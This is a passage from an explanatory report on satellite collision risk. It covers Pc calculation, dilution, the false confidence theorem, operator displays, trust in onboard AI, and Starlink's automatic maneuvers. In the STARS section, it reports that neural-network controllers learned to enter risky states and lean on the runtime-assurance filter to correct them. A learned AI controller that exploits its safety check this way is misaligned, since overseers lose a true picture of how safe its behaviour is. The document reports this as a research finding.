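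A warning means the squadron has found a close approach, not that the risk is high. The squadron leaves the risk assessment to the operators, who do it themselves or hire someone. NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) team assesses the risk for the agency's uncrewed missions.

### How Pc is calculated

NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) describes the usual method for short encounters. Software subtracts one object's position from the other's to get the predicted miss, and adds their covariances to get a joint covariance. It then encloses each object in a sphere and adds the two radii to get a combined radius, *R*. The method counts a collision if the centers come closer than *R*.

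At 10 km/s, the objects cover a kilometer of relative distance in a tenth of a second, so their paths are practically straight. Relative to one object, the other sweeps out a straight tube of radius *R*. An error along the tube changes only the moment of passing, which makes no difference to whether the objects touch. The problem therefore reduces to two dimensions, on the encounter plane, which is perpendicular to the relative velocity. The tube appears there as a circle, and Pc is the share of the uncertainty distribution that falls inside it:

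*Pc* = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) ∬ exp[−(*x* − *x*₀)²/2σ₁² − (*y* − *y*₀)²/2σ₂²] d*x* d*y*, over the circle *x*² + *y*² ≤ *R*²

Here (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the predicted miss on the plane, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations along the two axes of the uncertainty ellipse.

A computer with limited power, such as one on a satellite, can integrate over a square drawn around the circle instead. This requires only four evaluations of a standard function and gives an upper limit on the integral over the circle. When the objects are small compared with the uncertainty, the result is about 27 percent too high, because the square's area is that much larger. US Space Command's warning messages often contain the estimate based on the square.

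The method makes four assumptions:

- The two objects' errors are independent. This can fail for two satellites in low orbits, because an error in the forecast of atmospheric density affects both.
- The paths are straight and the covariances constant during the encounter.
- Position errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and velocity errors are negligible.
- The conjunction is a single, isolated event. This fails for objects that stay near each other, which accumulate risk over a long period.

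For the exceptions, NASA uses slower methods that add up the risk over time, or Monte Carlo simulation. All these methods also need covariances that match the real errors.

### Why worse data can lower the number

If *R* is much smaller than σ, and σ is the same in both directions, the probability density barely changes across the circle. Pc is then roughly the density at the circle's center multiplied by its area:

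*Pc* ≈ [exp(−*d*²/2σ²)/(2πσ²)] × π*R*² = (*R*²/2σ²) exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

where *d* is the predicted miss distance. Suppose the combined radius is 10 m and the predicted miss is 200 m. The table gives Pc in chances per million for four levels of uncertainty, with a predicted direct hit for comparison. The common threshold for a maneuver, 1 in 10,000, equals 100 on this scale.

| Position uncertainty σ | Pc, predicted miss of 200 m | Pc, predicted direct hit |
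|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 500 m | 185 | 200 |
| 141 m | 920 | 2,500 |
| 50 m | 6.7 | 19,800 |

When the position uncertainty has a standard deviation of 50 m, the collision probability (Pc) is low because the predicted miss of 200 m is four standard deviations from a direct hit. Increasing the standard deviation to 141 m raises Pc to about 9 in 10,000, because the true miss could easily be much smaller than predicted. Pc falls again as the uncertainty grows further, to about 1 in 100,000 at 2,000 m, because the possible positions are spread over such a large area that very few lie within 10 m of the other object.

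The calculated collision probability peaks when the position uncertainty σ equals *d*/√2, where *d* is the miss distance. In this example, that is 141 m. Above that value, worse data make the conjunction look safer even though the objects' paths haven't changed, an effect called dilution. When σ is 2,000 m, a 200 m miss and a direct hit have nearly the same calculated probability, and neither would reach the threshold.

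Hejduk and colleagues compare this with looking for two cars in a large parking lot. If one car is known to be at the north end and the other at the south end, they are not side by side. If nobody knows where either car is, they are still probably not side by side, but only because most pairs of cars in the lot aren't.

### What 1 in 10,000 means

NASA recommends acting when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 1 in 10,000 at the last moment when operators can still commit to a maneuver. NASA argues that the industry widely accepts this threshold and that it has balanced safety against disruption to missions. The threshold is not a physical boundary between safe and dangerous, and operators may choose a stricter one, such as 1 in 100,000. With the 1-in-10,000 threshold, a maneuver should lower Pc by a factor of about 30, to roughly 3 in a million, without raising the Pc of any other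 conjunction above the threshold.

An early maneuver can be smaller than a late one, because the change in path has longer to build up. But most alarms disappear as new tracking data arrive, so an operator who waits will often not need to maneuver at all.

Many small risks can also add up. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, combined the Pc values for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 and obtained a total of about 1.2 percent. Hubble can't maneuver, but they calculated that avoiding every conjunction above 1 in 10,000 a day ahead would have reduced the total by only 32 percent. About two-thirds of the calculated risk therefore came from conjunctions below that threshold.

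Morris and colleagues warn against reading the total as a frequency, which would mean that about 12 in 1,000 telescopes like Hubble would suffer a collision over the same period. If sensors could track the same pass repeatedly, with fresh measurement errors each time, the estimates would scatter around one fixed true miss. The covariance describes that scatter. Pc requires the probability of each possible true miss given one estimate, and deriving that from the covariance requires an assumption about which misses were likely before anyone took a measurement. The standard formula implicitly treats all misses as equally likely, which is a natural choice without other information but doesn't establish that they are equally common.

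### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is a symptom of a deeper problem with using probability to express ignorance about a fixed fact, in this case whether two objects are on a collision course. The probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to one, so any belief not assigned to a collision is assigned to a miss. An analyst who knows almost nothing about the orbits will therefore be almost certain that the satellite is safe.

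The false confidence theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a finite density, which includes most Bayesian methods. For any such method, some false statement will receive at least 99 percent belief in at least 99 percent of data sets, and the same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution almost never gives it more than 1 percent probability. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, yet it nearly always receives at least 99 percent belief. More data do not remove the problem, because the region can always be made smaller.

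The proof uses a false statement constructed for the purpose, and many such statements are of no practical interest, such as the statement that a satellite is outside one particular cubic millimeter. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that analysts must check case by case whether the problem affects a statement that matters. It does in conjunction analysis, because the statement that two objects will miss excludes only a small circle on the encounter plane. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5 percent confidence in a miss, even for two objects that are about to collide.

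They then calculated how often a threshold would detect a real head-on collision. They used 4.4 in 10,000, the level at which CARA then classed a conjunction as high risk. With an uncertainty of 10 combined radii, the threshold caught 91 percent of collisions. At 20 radii it caught 65 percent, and beyond about 34 it caught none. The small-object formula gives the same results. For a threshold *T*, the chance of missing a head-on collision is

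2*T*σ²/*R*², up to a maximum of 1

If an operator acts only when the estimated collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000, and the two objects have a combined radius of 10 m, the operator would miss 4 percent of impending collisions at a position uncertainty of 141 m, 50 percent at 500 m, and all of them above 707 m.

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a stated confidence. The satellite maneuvers if the ellipsoids overlap, with an allowance for the objects' size. They calculate that with ellipsoids of four standard deviations, collisions would occur in at most 0.227 percent of conjunctions. The real rate would be much lower, because that cap would hold even if every conjunction were on a collision course. Overlap means only that the data have not ruled out a collision, so an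 operator with days to spare can first seek more tracking data to shrink the ellipsoids. The cap also requires unbiased errors and correct covariances, so it would not hold if there were a steady error like the one in DART's GPS receiver.

### The case for keeping Pc

Hejduk and colleagues, writing for CARA, agree that a low Pc from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe, but they disagree about what an operator should do next. They treat the decision as a hypothesis test that assumes the objects will miss until evidence overturns that assumption. If Pc exceeds the threshold, the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. If Pc is low because the data are good, the conjunction is safe. If it is low because the data are poor, CARA draws no conclusion and the satellite stays on its path.

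They give several reasons for this default. Maneuvers carry their own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt the mission. Poor data are also a weak basis for planning a maneuver, which could make the situation worse. If the goal were to clear a region of three standard deviations, the least certain warnings would require the largest maneuvers. In the worked example, the predicted miss would have to be about 160 m if the uncertainty were 50 m, but about 6 km if it were 2,000 m.

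Another reason is debris that nobody can track. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) cite a NASA model that estimates there are about 300,000 objects in low orbit larger than 1 cm, which is big enough to disable a satellite. About 92 percent of them are not in the catalog. Operators already accept the risk from the uncataloged ones, so Hejduk and Snow consider it inconsistent to insist on large maneuvers whenever the data on a tracked object are ambiguous. One weakness of this comparison is that an operator can ask for more measurements of a tracked object but not of one that nobody has found.

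The burden of the alternatives is easier to measure. Salvatore Alfano introduced maximum Pc, a less demanding proposal than overlapping ellipsoids. Software shrinks the covariance, keeping its shape and the predicted miss fixed, until Pc peaks. Hejduk and Snow applied several methods to NASA's warnings from October 2018 to December 2023. The table gives the number of events per spacecraft per year that would require action one day before closest approach.

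| Reason to act | Orbits at 350–500 km | Orbits at 600–800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Pc above 1 in 10,000 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Pc below the threshold but diluted, with maximum Pc above it | 3.5 more | 1.1 more |
| Three-standard-deviation region reaches the combined-radius circle | 247 | 78 |

These figures are a strong practical argument against the overlap rule for missions that plan each maneuver by hand. The argument is weaker for automated constellations, since Starlink satellites already maneuver about 36 to 46 times a year each. The case against maximum Pc is also much weaker. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues feared that maximum Pc would become unworkable once a new radar enlarged the catalog, but by 2024, Hejduk and Snow judged that operators could probably handle the extra events.

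Much of the dispute arises because CARA asks how likely a collision is given the estimate, while Balch and colleagues ask how likely the estimate is to reveal a collision that is going to happen. In the worked example with an uncertainty of 2,000 m, a Pc of 12 in a million may be a fair summary of the odds, since nearly all such encounters are misses, but a real collision would produce almost the same number. Hejduk and colleagues go too far in recommending that Pc be treated as equally reliable whether or not it is diluted. Their arguments support leaving the satellite where it is, but they do not make the diluted number more informative.

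A method that Sweetser and colleagues published in 2020 can be used to compare the two approaches. It calculates the probability that a threshold would flag a direct hit, much as Balch and colleagues did. Hejduk and Snow suggest combining this probability with a debris model's estimate of a satellite's lifetime collision risk. If the lifetime risk from trackable objects is 4 in 10,000 and operators would prevent 90 percent of those collisions, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. Operators could then weigh that reduction against the number of maneuvers it requires.

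### Other signs that operators check

Before Pc existed, operators judged conjunctions by miss distance alone. Because a 200 m miss is comfortable if the uncertainty is 20 m but worrying if it is 200 m, they needed large safety distances and had many false alarms. NASA still recommends acting if the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius, whatever the Pc. It expects to need this rule rarely, because such a small miss usually pushes Pc over the threshold anyway. The exception is a badly diluted case, like the direct hit in the top row of the worked example.

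Operators can also use maximum Pc to flag conjunctions where better data could change their decision. In that same row, the ordinary Pc for the 200 m miss is 12 in a million, but the maximum is 920 in a million. Satcat, a commercial service, marks such conjunctions as diluted and reports both numbers. The maximum is not a true worst case, because it keeps the predicted miss at 200 m, and new tracking data might reduce that to 20 m.

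#### Data age

In one NASA example, an operator submits a predicted path at noon, starting from the satellite's position at midnight. If screening takes 8 hours and analysis another 2, the data are 22 hours old by the time anyone can act on them. For low orbits, the agency asks operators to send a new prediction every day, or three times a day if the orbit dips below 500 km, where drag is stronger.

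The estimate's reliability also depends on the age of the other object's tracking data. NASA usually considers a forecast unfit to base a maneuver on if it covers a longer period than the measurements used to calculate the orbit.

#### Covariance realism

A covariance is realistic if actual errors are as large as it predicts. Operators can test this by comparing old forecasts with the more accurate positions they later obtain. If far more than a third of the errors along one axis exceed the predicted standard deviation, the covariance is too small.

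Pc is extremely sensitive to errors in the covariance. If the true uncertainty in the worked example is 141 m but the covariance gives 50 m, the calculated Pc is about 7 in a million instead of 920 in a million, and there is no warning. A covariance that is too large can also hide the danger, through dilution. Hejduk and Snow note that poor tracking and errors in space weather forecasts often add uncertainty that the covariance doesn't fully reflect.

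Adding process noise, an allowance for random disturbances that the orbit model leaves out, can make a covariance more realistic. *Realistic Covariance Generation for the GPM Spacecraft* describes how to do this for a NASA satellite that measures rain and snow. Another approach is to calculate a range of possible Pc values that allows for errors in the covariances and object sizes, as Newman, Hejduk and Johnson describe in *Operational Implementation of a Pc Uncertainty Construct for Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*.

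#### The trend across updates

The worked example, read from top to bottom, also shows how a conjunction typically develops. When software first finds it, about a week ahead, the uncertainty is large and Pc is low. Pc then rises as tracking data accumulate. If the objects are going to miss, it peaks and drops sharply, and if they are going to collide, it keeps rising. A rising Pc is therefore normal several days ahead, and a low Pc at that stage does not yet mean that a collision is unlikely.

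Real trends are less regular because each update also changes the predicted miss distance. Operators need to know why Pc changed, because it can fall without the conjunction becoming any safer. In the example, if sensors lost track of an object and its uncertainty grew from 500 m to 2,000 m, Pc would fall from 185 to 12 in a million.

### When analysts disagree

In April 2021, the European Union's space tracking service warned that a defunct weather satellite and a spent rocket stage had a 1 in 5 chance of colliding. Other analyses put the chance at 1 in 50, according to *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023). Neither object could maneuver, and they passed without touching.

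The miss does not show which estimate was better, since a miss was more likely than a collision under both. Both were also far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so either would have given an operator reason to move a working satellite. The same tenfold gap would matter much more near the threshold, where one analyst might calculate 3 in 10,000, which is above it, and another 3 in 100,000, which is below it.

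Silverstein doesn't identify the cause of the gap, but by the formula, a small difference in σ could explain it. If the uncertainty was the same in both directions, a Pc of 1 in 5 requires σ to be at most about 1.5 times the combined radius, and 1 in 50 allows up to about 5 times. For a combined radius of 5 m, those limits are 7.5 m and 25 m, which are close together for objects that travel more than 7 km every second.

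Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains why NASA and the US Department of Defense often get different results even though they share a catalog. The department generally uses default sizes of 5 m for a satellite, 3 m for a rocket body and 1 m for debris, while NASA uses the real size of its own satellites. For a 2 m satellite and a 1 m fragment, the defaults would double the combined size and make Pc four times as high. NASA's analysts also refine the orbits by hand and recalculate as soon as new tracking data arrive, while the department relies mainly on automatic updates about every eight hours. Newman, who works for NASA, recommends that the agency use its own figure but doesn't describe either as wrong.

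In *Needed*, a column in Aerospace America, the orbital dynamics researcher Moriba Jah treats differences like the ones Newman describes as evidence that Pc is subjective. He accepts that Pc can be meaningful when the data are good and plentiful. He proposes that analysts ask whether the data leave a collision possible, then weigh how much debris it would create. However, the differences Newman describes come from the inputs, and Jah's test would need most of the same inputs.

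### Bad data from other operators

The best forecast of a working satellite's path often comes from its operator, who knows which maneuvers are planned. In a July report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) describes serious problems with the forecasts it receives. Some are physically implausible, such as those that show a satellite in a stable circular orbit falling back to Earth. Others differ greatly from the satellite's actual path or are consistently off in one direction. Some have covariances too small to account for the real errors. SpaceX often attributes the inaccuracies to unreliable thrusters or badly planned maneuvers.

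Some operators of maneuvering satellites publish nothing for long periods, or maneuver at short notice without sharing their plans. An unannounced maneuver can make the probability of collision (Pc) meaningless, because the covariance describes uncertainty about the old path.

SpaceX doesn't say which operators' forecasts have these faults or how common the faults are. It also has an interest here, since the same report urges the commission to impose reporting duties on its competitors. But it operates the largest constellation and screens its satellites against everyone else's forecasts, so it is well placed to notice such errors. Software can easily detect an implausible trajectory by checking whether a satellite in that orbit could follow it. An overconfident covariance is harder to catch, since the forecast can look normal and produce a misleadingly low Pc.

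## How is uncertainty shown to operators, and does it help them?

An overconfident covariance does harm when someone relies on it. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) notes that satellite operators currently decide whether to maneuver, even though scarce observations often make collision probabilities unreliable. A display that showed only the probability would hide how unreliable it is. But operators have limited time, and extra information can distract them. An indicator of uncertainty is useful if it could change the operator's decision and arrives in time to act on.

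### Four decisions and their deadlines

Operators who supervise an autonomous spacecraft have to approve plans, change limits, take control, and sometimes wait for better data. Each decision depends on different information.

| Decision | Indicator that could change it | When the indicator must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | The range of predicted outcomes, and how close each comes to a limit | Before the last contact in which the ground can send or cancel the plan |
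| Change a limit | Whether the craft can still obey the new limit from its current state | Before the ground sends the new value |
| Take control | A watchdog warning, frequent interventions by runtime assurance, or disagreement between independent sensors | Earlier than the harm by at least the response delay |
| Wait for better data | When the next measurement is due, and how much it should reduce the uncertainty | Before the last moment to commit to a maneuver |

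Changing a limit can create a hazard even when the new limit is stricter. The servicer in the earlier examples, 100 m from its target and closing at 0.40 m/s, needs 80 m to stop. If an operator raised the minimum distance from 20 m to 30 m, the servicer would have only 70 m in which to stop. It would be outside its safe set as soon as the command took effect, even though its motion had not changed. An interface should therefore check a proposed limit against the craft's expected state when the command arrives.

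Warnings that call for a takeover often come too late for operators on the ground to act. The BetterNet watchdog on the AFRL CubeSat gave about 350 seconds of warning. If an operator took 300 seconds to review it, only 50 seconds would remain to relay signals and respond, even with a ground station in view. A backup controller on board could use the full 350 seconds. The warning would mainly help operators afterward, when they decide whether to let the network control the satellite again.

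Conjunctions usually leave more time. In the worked example with a predicted miss of 200 m, Pc is 185 in a million when the position uncertainty is 500 m, which is above the usual maneuver threshold of 100 in a million. If the next measurement cut the uncertainty to 50 m and left the predicted miss unchanged, Pc would fall to 7 in a million. An operator who knows that this measurement is due six hours before the deadline has a good reason to wait, but if it is due an hour after the deadline, the current Pc is a reason to maneuver.

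### The STARS interface

AFRL's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) program designed an interface for several of these decisions. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for an operator who supervises a satellite flown by a neural network. The team refined the design with members of the US Space Force.

The operator states a preference, such as saving time or fuel, and the interface shows several courses of action as predicted trajectories. Each comes from a different algorithm, trained with its own priorities and starting conditions. The operator then selects one or substitutes their own plan.

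A second window lists the constraints that runtime assurance enforces, such as minimum distance and battery charge. The operator can drag them into a different order of priority, type in new values or switch some of them off. Help cards use diagrams to explain how each constraint works. A timeline shows when runtime assurance intervened and which constraint triggered it. If the satellite still behaves unacceptably, the operator can override the network with scripted commands.

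Operators mainly influence the constraints, because the network itself is hard to adjust. The team had hoped to let operators change the relative importance of mission goals in flight, but the method was not mature enough. Operators can instead choose between networks that engineers trained in advance, such as a fuel-saving one and a more aggressive one.

The timeline could show operators when a network depends on its runtime assurance filter to stay safe. In training experiments, the STARS team found that networks developed this dependence if they were not penalized for the filter's interventions. They entered risky states and relied on the filter to correct them. A satellite flown by such a network would stay within its limits, so a display that reported only broken limits would show nothing wrong, but the timeline would show the frequent interventions.

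The published images of the interface are mock-ups, and Hobbs and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the interface improves operators' awareness or trust. No such test seems to have been published by early December 2026. The ability to switch off constraints particularly needs testing, since an operator could use it to stop a filter that was intervening for good reason.

### What a distant spacecraft did, and why

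Operators of a deep-space craft often have to work out what it has already done. With conventional software, they can compare the telemetry with a single prediction. Autonomous software may respond to events in many acceptable ways, so telemetry that differs from the most likely prediction does not necessarily indicate a fault.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, designed displays of a spacecraft's decisions, the reasons for them and the craft's condition, for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Before sending a plan, operators see the results of thousands of simulations, grouped by similar outcome, with a probability for each group. When telemetry arrives, they compare it with the closest group and filter the event log for anything the simulations did not predict. Another display shows the onboard planner's decisions with thumbnails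 of the images it used.

The spacecraft's radio link is too slow to send all the evidence behind every decision. If the craft looks for plumes erupting from Triton and reports none, there may have been no plumes, or the detector's threshold may have been too high. Castano and colleagues propose software that combines several reports with models of the craft and its surroundings to estimate how likely each explanation is.

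A simplified calculation shows how this works. Assume that a plume is visible on half of all opportunities, a working detector finds 90 percent of visible plumes, and there is a 1 percent chance that the detector is broken and finds nothing. A working detector would miss or see no plume on 55 percent of opportunities, so it would report nothing five times in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. A broken one would always do so. After five empty reports, the chance that the detector is broken is

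0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The probability of a fault has risen from 1 percent to 17 percent, and no image has reached Earth yet. That increase may justify using part of the next contact to download one. The result depends heavily on how often plumes are assumed to occur, so the display should show that assumption too.

Castano and colleagues tried mock-ups of the displays with six people over three days. Two belonged to the research team and the others worked on missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At first, participants saw only rough predictions and argued about which observations to give up. Later, they saw detailed simulations, which showed a 2 percent chance of completing all the observations they wanted. One scientist said a team could have spent a month arguing without knowing this was possible.

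Probabilities also changed how participants negotiated. When a new observation reduced the chance of an existing one from almost 100 percent to 70 percent, the scientist responsible for the existing one felt that the plan had compromised it, although it would still probably happen. The study was too small, and too closely tied to the design team, to measure whether the displays improve decisions. It does suggest that the timing of showing people a distribution can matter as much as whether they see it.

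Explaining a decision also requires a record of what the operators wanted. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who work on Mars rover missions and found that scientists and engineers develop their intentions gradually, through repeated discussion, which makes them hard to write down for software.

### Trust, vigilance and false alarms

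An operator with calibrated trust relies on a system where it performs well and not elsewhere. Overreliance means accepting bad output, often because the system has usually been right. Too little trust is also a problem. In their 2026 paper on testing, Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators will not fly a system that lacks testing, and it can't get enough testing because nobody will fly it.

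*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes that operators build trust in stages. They first give the software data from past missions and judge its responses. In the final stage, the software acts alone within types of action that people have approved in advance. Replaying old data lets operators find failures before they can do harm, but only in situations that occurred on past missions.

Real operations provide little of this feedback. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) describes two mistakes an operator can make: maneuvering when the objects would have missed, and not maneuvering when they will collide. Low orbit has dozens of conjunctions a day, yet the paper counts only one collision as an example of the second mistake, between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009. Most operators will never see a collision they failed to prevent, so they mainly learn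 from experience that alarms are false.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. According to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026), operators have to assess about two conjunction alerts per satellite per week by hand, even after filtering. At that rate, a company with 100 satellites would get an alert about every 50 minutes, day and night.

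Machine learning could reduce this burden or add to it. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert et al., 2025) presents a study by MDA Space, which builds space robots, and the engineering firm Critical Systems Labs. The learned model runs on the ground, where it looks for anomalies in a robot's telemetry and shows them to operators, but it has no control over the robot. Operators still review the telemetry themselves, and fixed rules still check it. The guiding principle is that adding the model should make the whole system safer.

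Complacency could defeat that purpose even if the model is good. Suppose operators alone catch 90 percent of anomalies, and a model that errs independently catches 80 percent. Together they would catch 98 percent. But if operators relax and catch only 40 percent, the combined figure falls to 88 percent, less than operators caught without the model. Gasperski and colleagues include human factors in their safety argument and list reasons to doubt each claim, but they have not finished answering those doubts.

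Their early tests also raise concerns about false alarms. In one set, engineers made small changes, such as a one-second shift, to recordings that the model had correctly classified as normal. The best models wrongly reported an anomaly in 20 percent of these tests. In another set of 3,970 tests, the models detected 96.7 percent of anomalies but recognized only 50 percent of normal cases. The overall pass rate implies that only about ten of the tests were normal cases, so the 50 percent figure is very uncertain.

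Far more normal cases are needed because anomalies are rare. If one telemetry recording in 1,000 contains an anomaly, a model that wrongly flags 5 percent of normal recordings will produce about 50 false alarms for each real anomaly. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, about half its alarms will be false.

### Experiments on displays

Operators who take control also need situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who only monitor a distant system can lose this awareness and may then have to rebuild it during an emergency. *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) tested whether better displays help. The participants came from around a university campus and were not trained satellite operators.

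#### Monitoring a rendezvous

In the first experiment, 33 people watched a simulated servicer approach a tumbling piece of debris. They could not intervene. Eleven used a conventional display with text and two-dimensional graphs, eleven used a three-dimensional view on a screen, and eleven used virtual reality.

The three-dimensional views showed the uncertainty as a tube along the servicer's predicted path and an ellipsoid around the debris. The tube grew wider as the servicer's future position became less certain. A collision was possible where the two shapes overlapped. Yellow meant that more sensor data would arrive before the possible collision, so waiting could help, and red meant that no more data would arrive before then.

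People using the on-screen 3D view understood the situation better than those using the conventional display, by 1.34 standard deviations, and anticipated events better, by 1.21. Virtual reality's advantages over the conventional display were 1.10 and 1.08. These effects are large but imprecise, because each group had 11 people. The 1.34, for example, is roughly compatible with a true difference anywhere from 0.4 to 2.3.

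On one task, users correctly called out fewer changes in fuel, battery charge and time to the next event with virtual reality than with the conventional display, a difference of 2.04 standard deviations. The difference came from the fuel and battery readings, which moved with the satellites. There was no significant difference for countdowns, which stayed in a fixed place.

#### Supervising a rendezvous

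In the second experiment, 45 people could choose when the servicer fired its thrusters, or abort the approach. They could also switch on a light to get better information from the sensor. The light shrank the keep-out zone but drained the battery, and the servicer could not abort with a flat battery.

The 3D views improved scores only in the hardest scenarios, where few combinations of choices led to success. For the on-screen version, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The number of collisions, the number of successful missions and situational awareness did not differ significantly between displays.

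On a second visit, everyone used the conventional display. People who had trained in virtual reality understood the situation better, by 1.20 standard deviations, than those who had trained on the conventional display. In the hardest scenarios, however, the virtual reality group scored lower than people who had trained with the on-screen 3D view.

All the displays in both experiments contained the same information, so the results compare ways of presenting uncertainty and can't show whether people do better when uncertainty is shown than when it isn't. Trained operators might also react differently. Buchner cites evidence from air traffic control that 3D displays improved awareness at all levels of experience, but that highly experienced users rated them lower.

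#### Checking a system's recommendations

In a third experiment, twelve people worked with software that examined satellite images for troop movements. For each image, they saw the software's recommendation and a direct display of its confidence, along with a visual image, a thermal image and a chart showing whether any data was missing. Whenever the software was wrong, at least one of these three sources conflicted with its recommendation.

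Participants reviewed 94 percent of the recommendations, yet their answers were correct only 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for the software alone. Buchner's figures imply that they caught somewhat less than half of the wrong recommendations they reviewed and rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones. People therefore relied on the software too much in some cases and too little in others, and these mistakes nearly canceled out the benefit of their checking.

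Participants were most likely to notice an error when the visual image contradicted the software, and they spent the least time on the missing-data chart. The image was always on the left, where participants tended to start, and the chart was the least familiar of the three displays. Buchner's experiment did not vary the order, so it can't separate these explanations. The experiment also always displayed the software's confidence, so it can't show whether that number helped.

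In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft anomalies with advice from an AI system. They performed significantly worse when the diagnosis was more uncertain, and detailed explanations helped most in those cases. Operators may therefore gain more from seeing why a diagnosis is doubtful than from a confidence figure alone, although the experiment compared explanations rather than ways of displaying probability.

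### A traffic light or the full distribution?

The simplest way to present risk is a traffic light, with green for safe, yellow for caution and red for danger. Its main advantage is that operators can check a fixed light at a glance, which matters when a single team receives dozens of alerts a day. Buchner's results indirectly support this, since people missed readings that moved and paid little attention to a chart they found unfamiliar.

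The main objection to using a single color is that it combines the size of a risk with the quality of the evidence. A light based on the usual Pc threshold would be green for a conjunction that good data show to be safe, and also for a diluted one, where Pc is low only because the data are poor. In the diluted case, the operator should probably request another measurement.

A full distribution would make that difference visible. The Triton exercise also showed that a summary can hide an unlikely outcome that people care about. But distributions take time to interpret, and Castano and colleagues expect that more complicated plans could produce 20 or more groups of outcomes. A team planning a flyby weeks ahead can reasonably review that many, but someone with five minutes of contact with a satellite can't.

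Even a full distribution can't reveal an error that the software doesn't account for. With DART's faulty navigation data, a traffic-light display could have stayed green until the impact, and a distribution would have been centered on the wrong position. To catch such an error, operators need data provenance, a record of which sensors produced an estimate, how old their measurements were and whether the estimate matched one from an independent source.

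For urgent decisions, the evidence favors a light in a fixed position, with a separate mark for data quality beside it and the details one click away. Satcat's label for diluted conjunctions already works as such a mark. Putting provenance in a separate chart is riskier, because Buchner's participants paid little attention to the one they had. For plans that a team can discuss over days, operators should see the full range of outcomes from the start.

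This is still an inference, because none of the experiments directly compared a traffic light with a distribution. A better test would give trained operators a realistic stream of conjunctions, including some with a low Pc from good data and some with a low Pc from poor data. It would measure how often operators using each display requested another measurement when they should have, and how many unnecessary maneuvers they made.

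## Who decides when satellites maneuver automatically?

Starlink satellites usually avoid collisions without waiting for an operator. Starlink is SpaceX's broadband constellation of more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in July that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026. That is about 1,140 a day. People make most of their decisions beforehand, when they choose the risk threshold for a maneuver, write the software and reach agreements with other operators.

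### How a Starlink satellite plans a maneuver

The process starts on the ground, according to *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues at NASA and SpaceX. Every eight hours, the US Space Force screens the satellites' predicted paths for close approaches. It searches such a large region around each path that its warning messages give the satellite information about the objects around it, including those it would meet only if it maneuvered.

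About every ten minutes, software on the satellite recalculates its position and looks 48 hours ahead. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned box, the software plans a maneuver to keep it inside. It then checks the planned path against the warning messages. If it finds a high-risk conjunction, it changes the path and checks again until the risk is acceptable. The satellite sends the plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

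Routine planning can change a maneuver only if it is more than 12 hours away, or more than 3 hours away for satellites that are climbing or descending. After that cutoff, only the collision avoidance software can change the plan.

| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Choose the threshold, assign orbits, agree on rules with other operators | People at SpaceX |
| Compare predicted paths with the catalog | Ground software run by the Space Force and, more recently, by SpaceX |
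| Estimate position, plan maneuvers and check them for conjunctions | Software on the satellite |
| Fire the thrusters | The satellite, without approval of the individual maneuver |
| Publish the new predicted path | Ground software, using data from the satellite |
| Contact another operator about an unusual case | People at SpaceX |

The agreements between operators specify whose satellite moves. Under its agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the maneuvers needed to avoid collisions between the two fleets. In return, NASA shares its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them.

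SpaceX typically makes a different arrangement with operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision until the time of closest approach gets near, and then Starlink takes over. SpaceX calls this time-domain deconfliction. If the other operator fails to act, or reduces the risk only partly, the Starlink satellite still has time to move.

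SpaceX reports that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times over a six-month period. Apart from maneuvers agreed on in this way, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times.

### Would human approval take too long?

SpaceX uses an encounter from late 2025 to argue for automatic maneuvers. According to Starlink, one of its satellites was due to pass about 9,000 m from another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its predicted path. Five hours before closest approach, the other satellite maneuvered, reducing the predicted miss distance to about 60 m.

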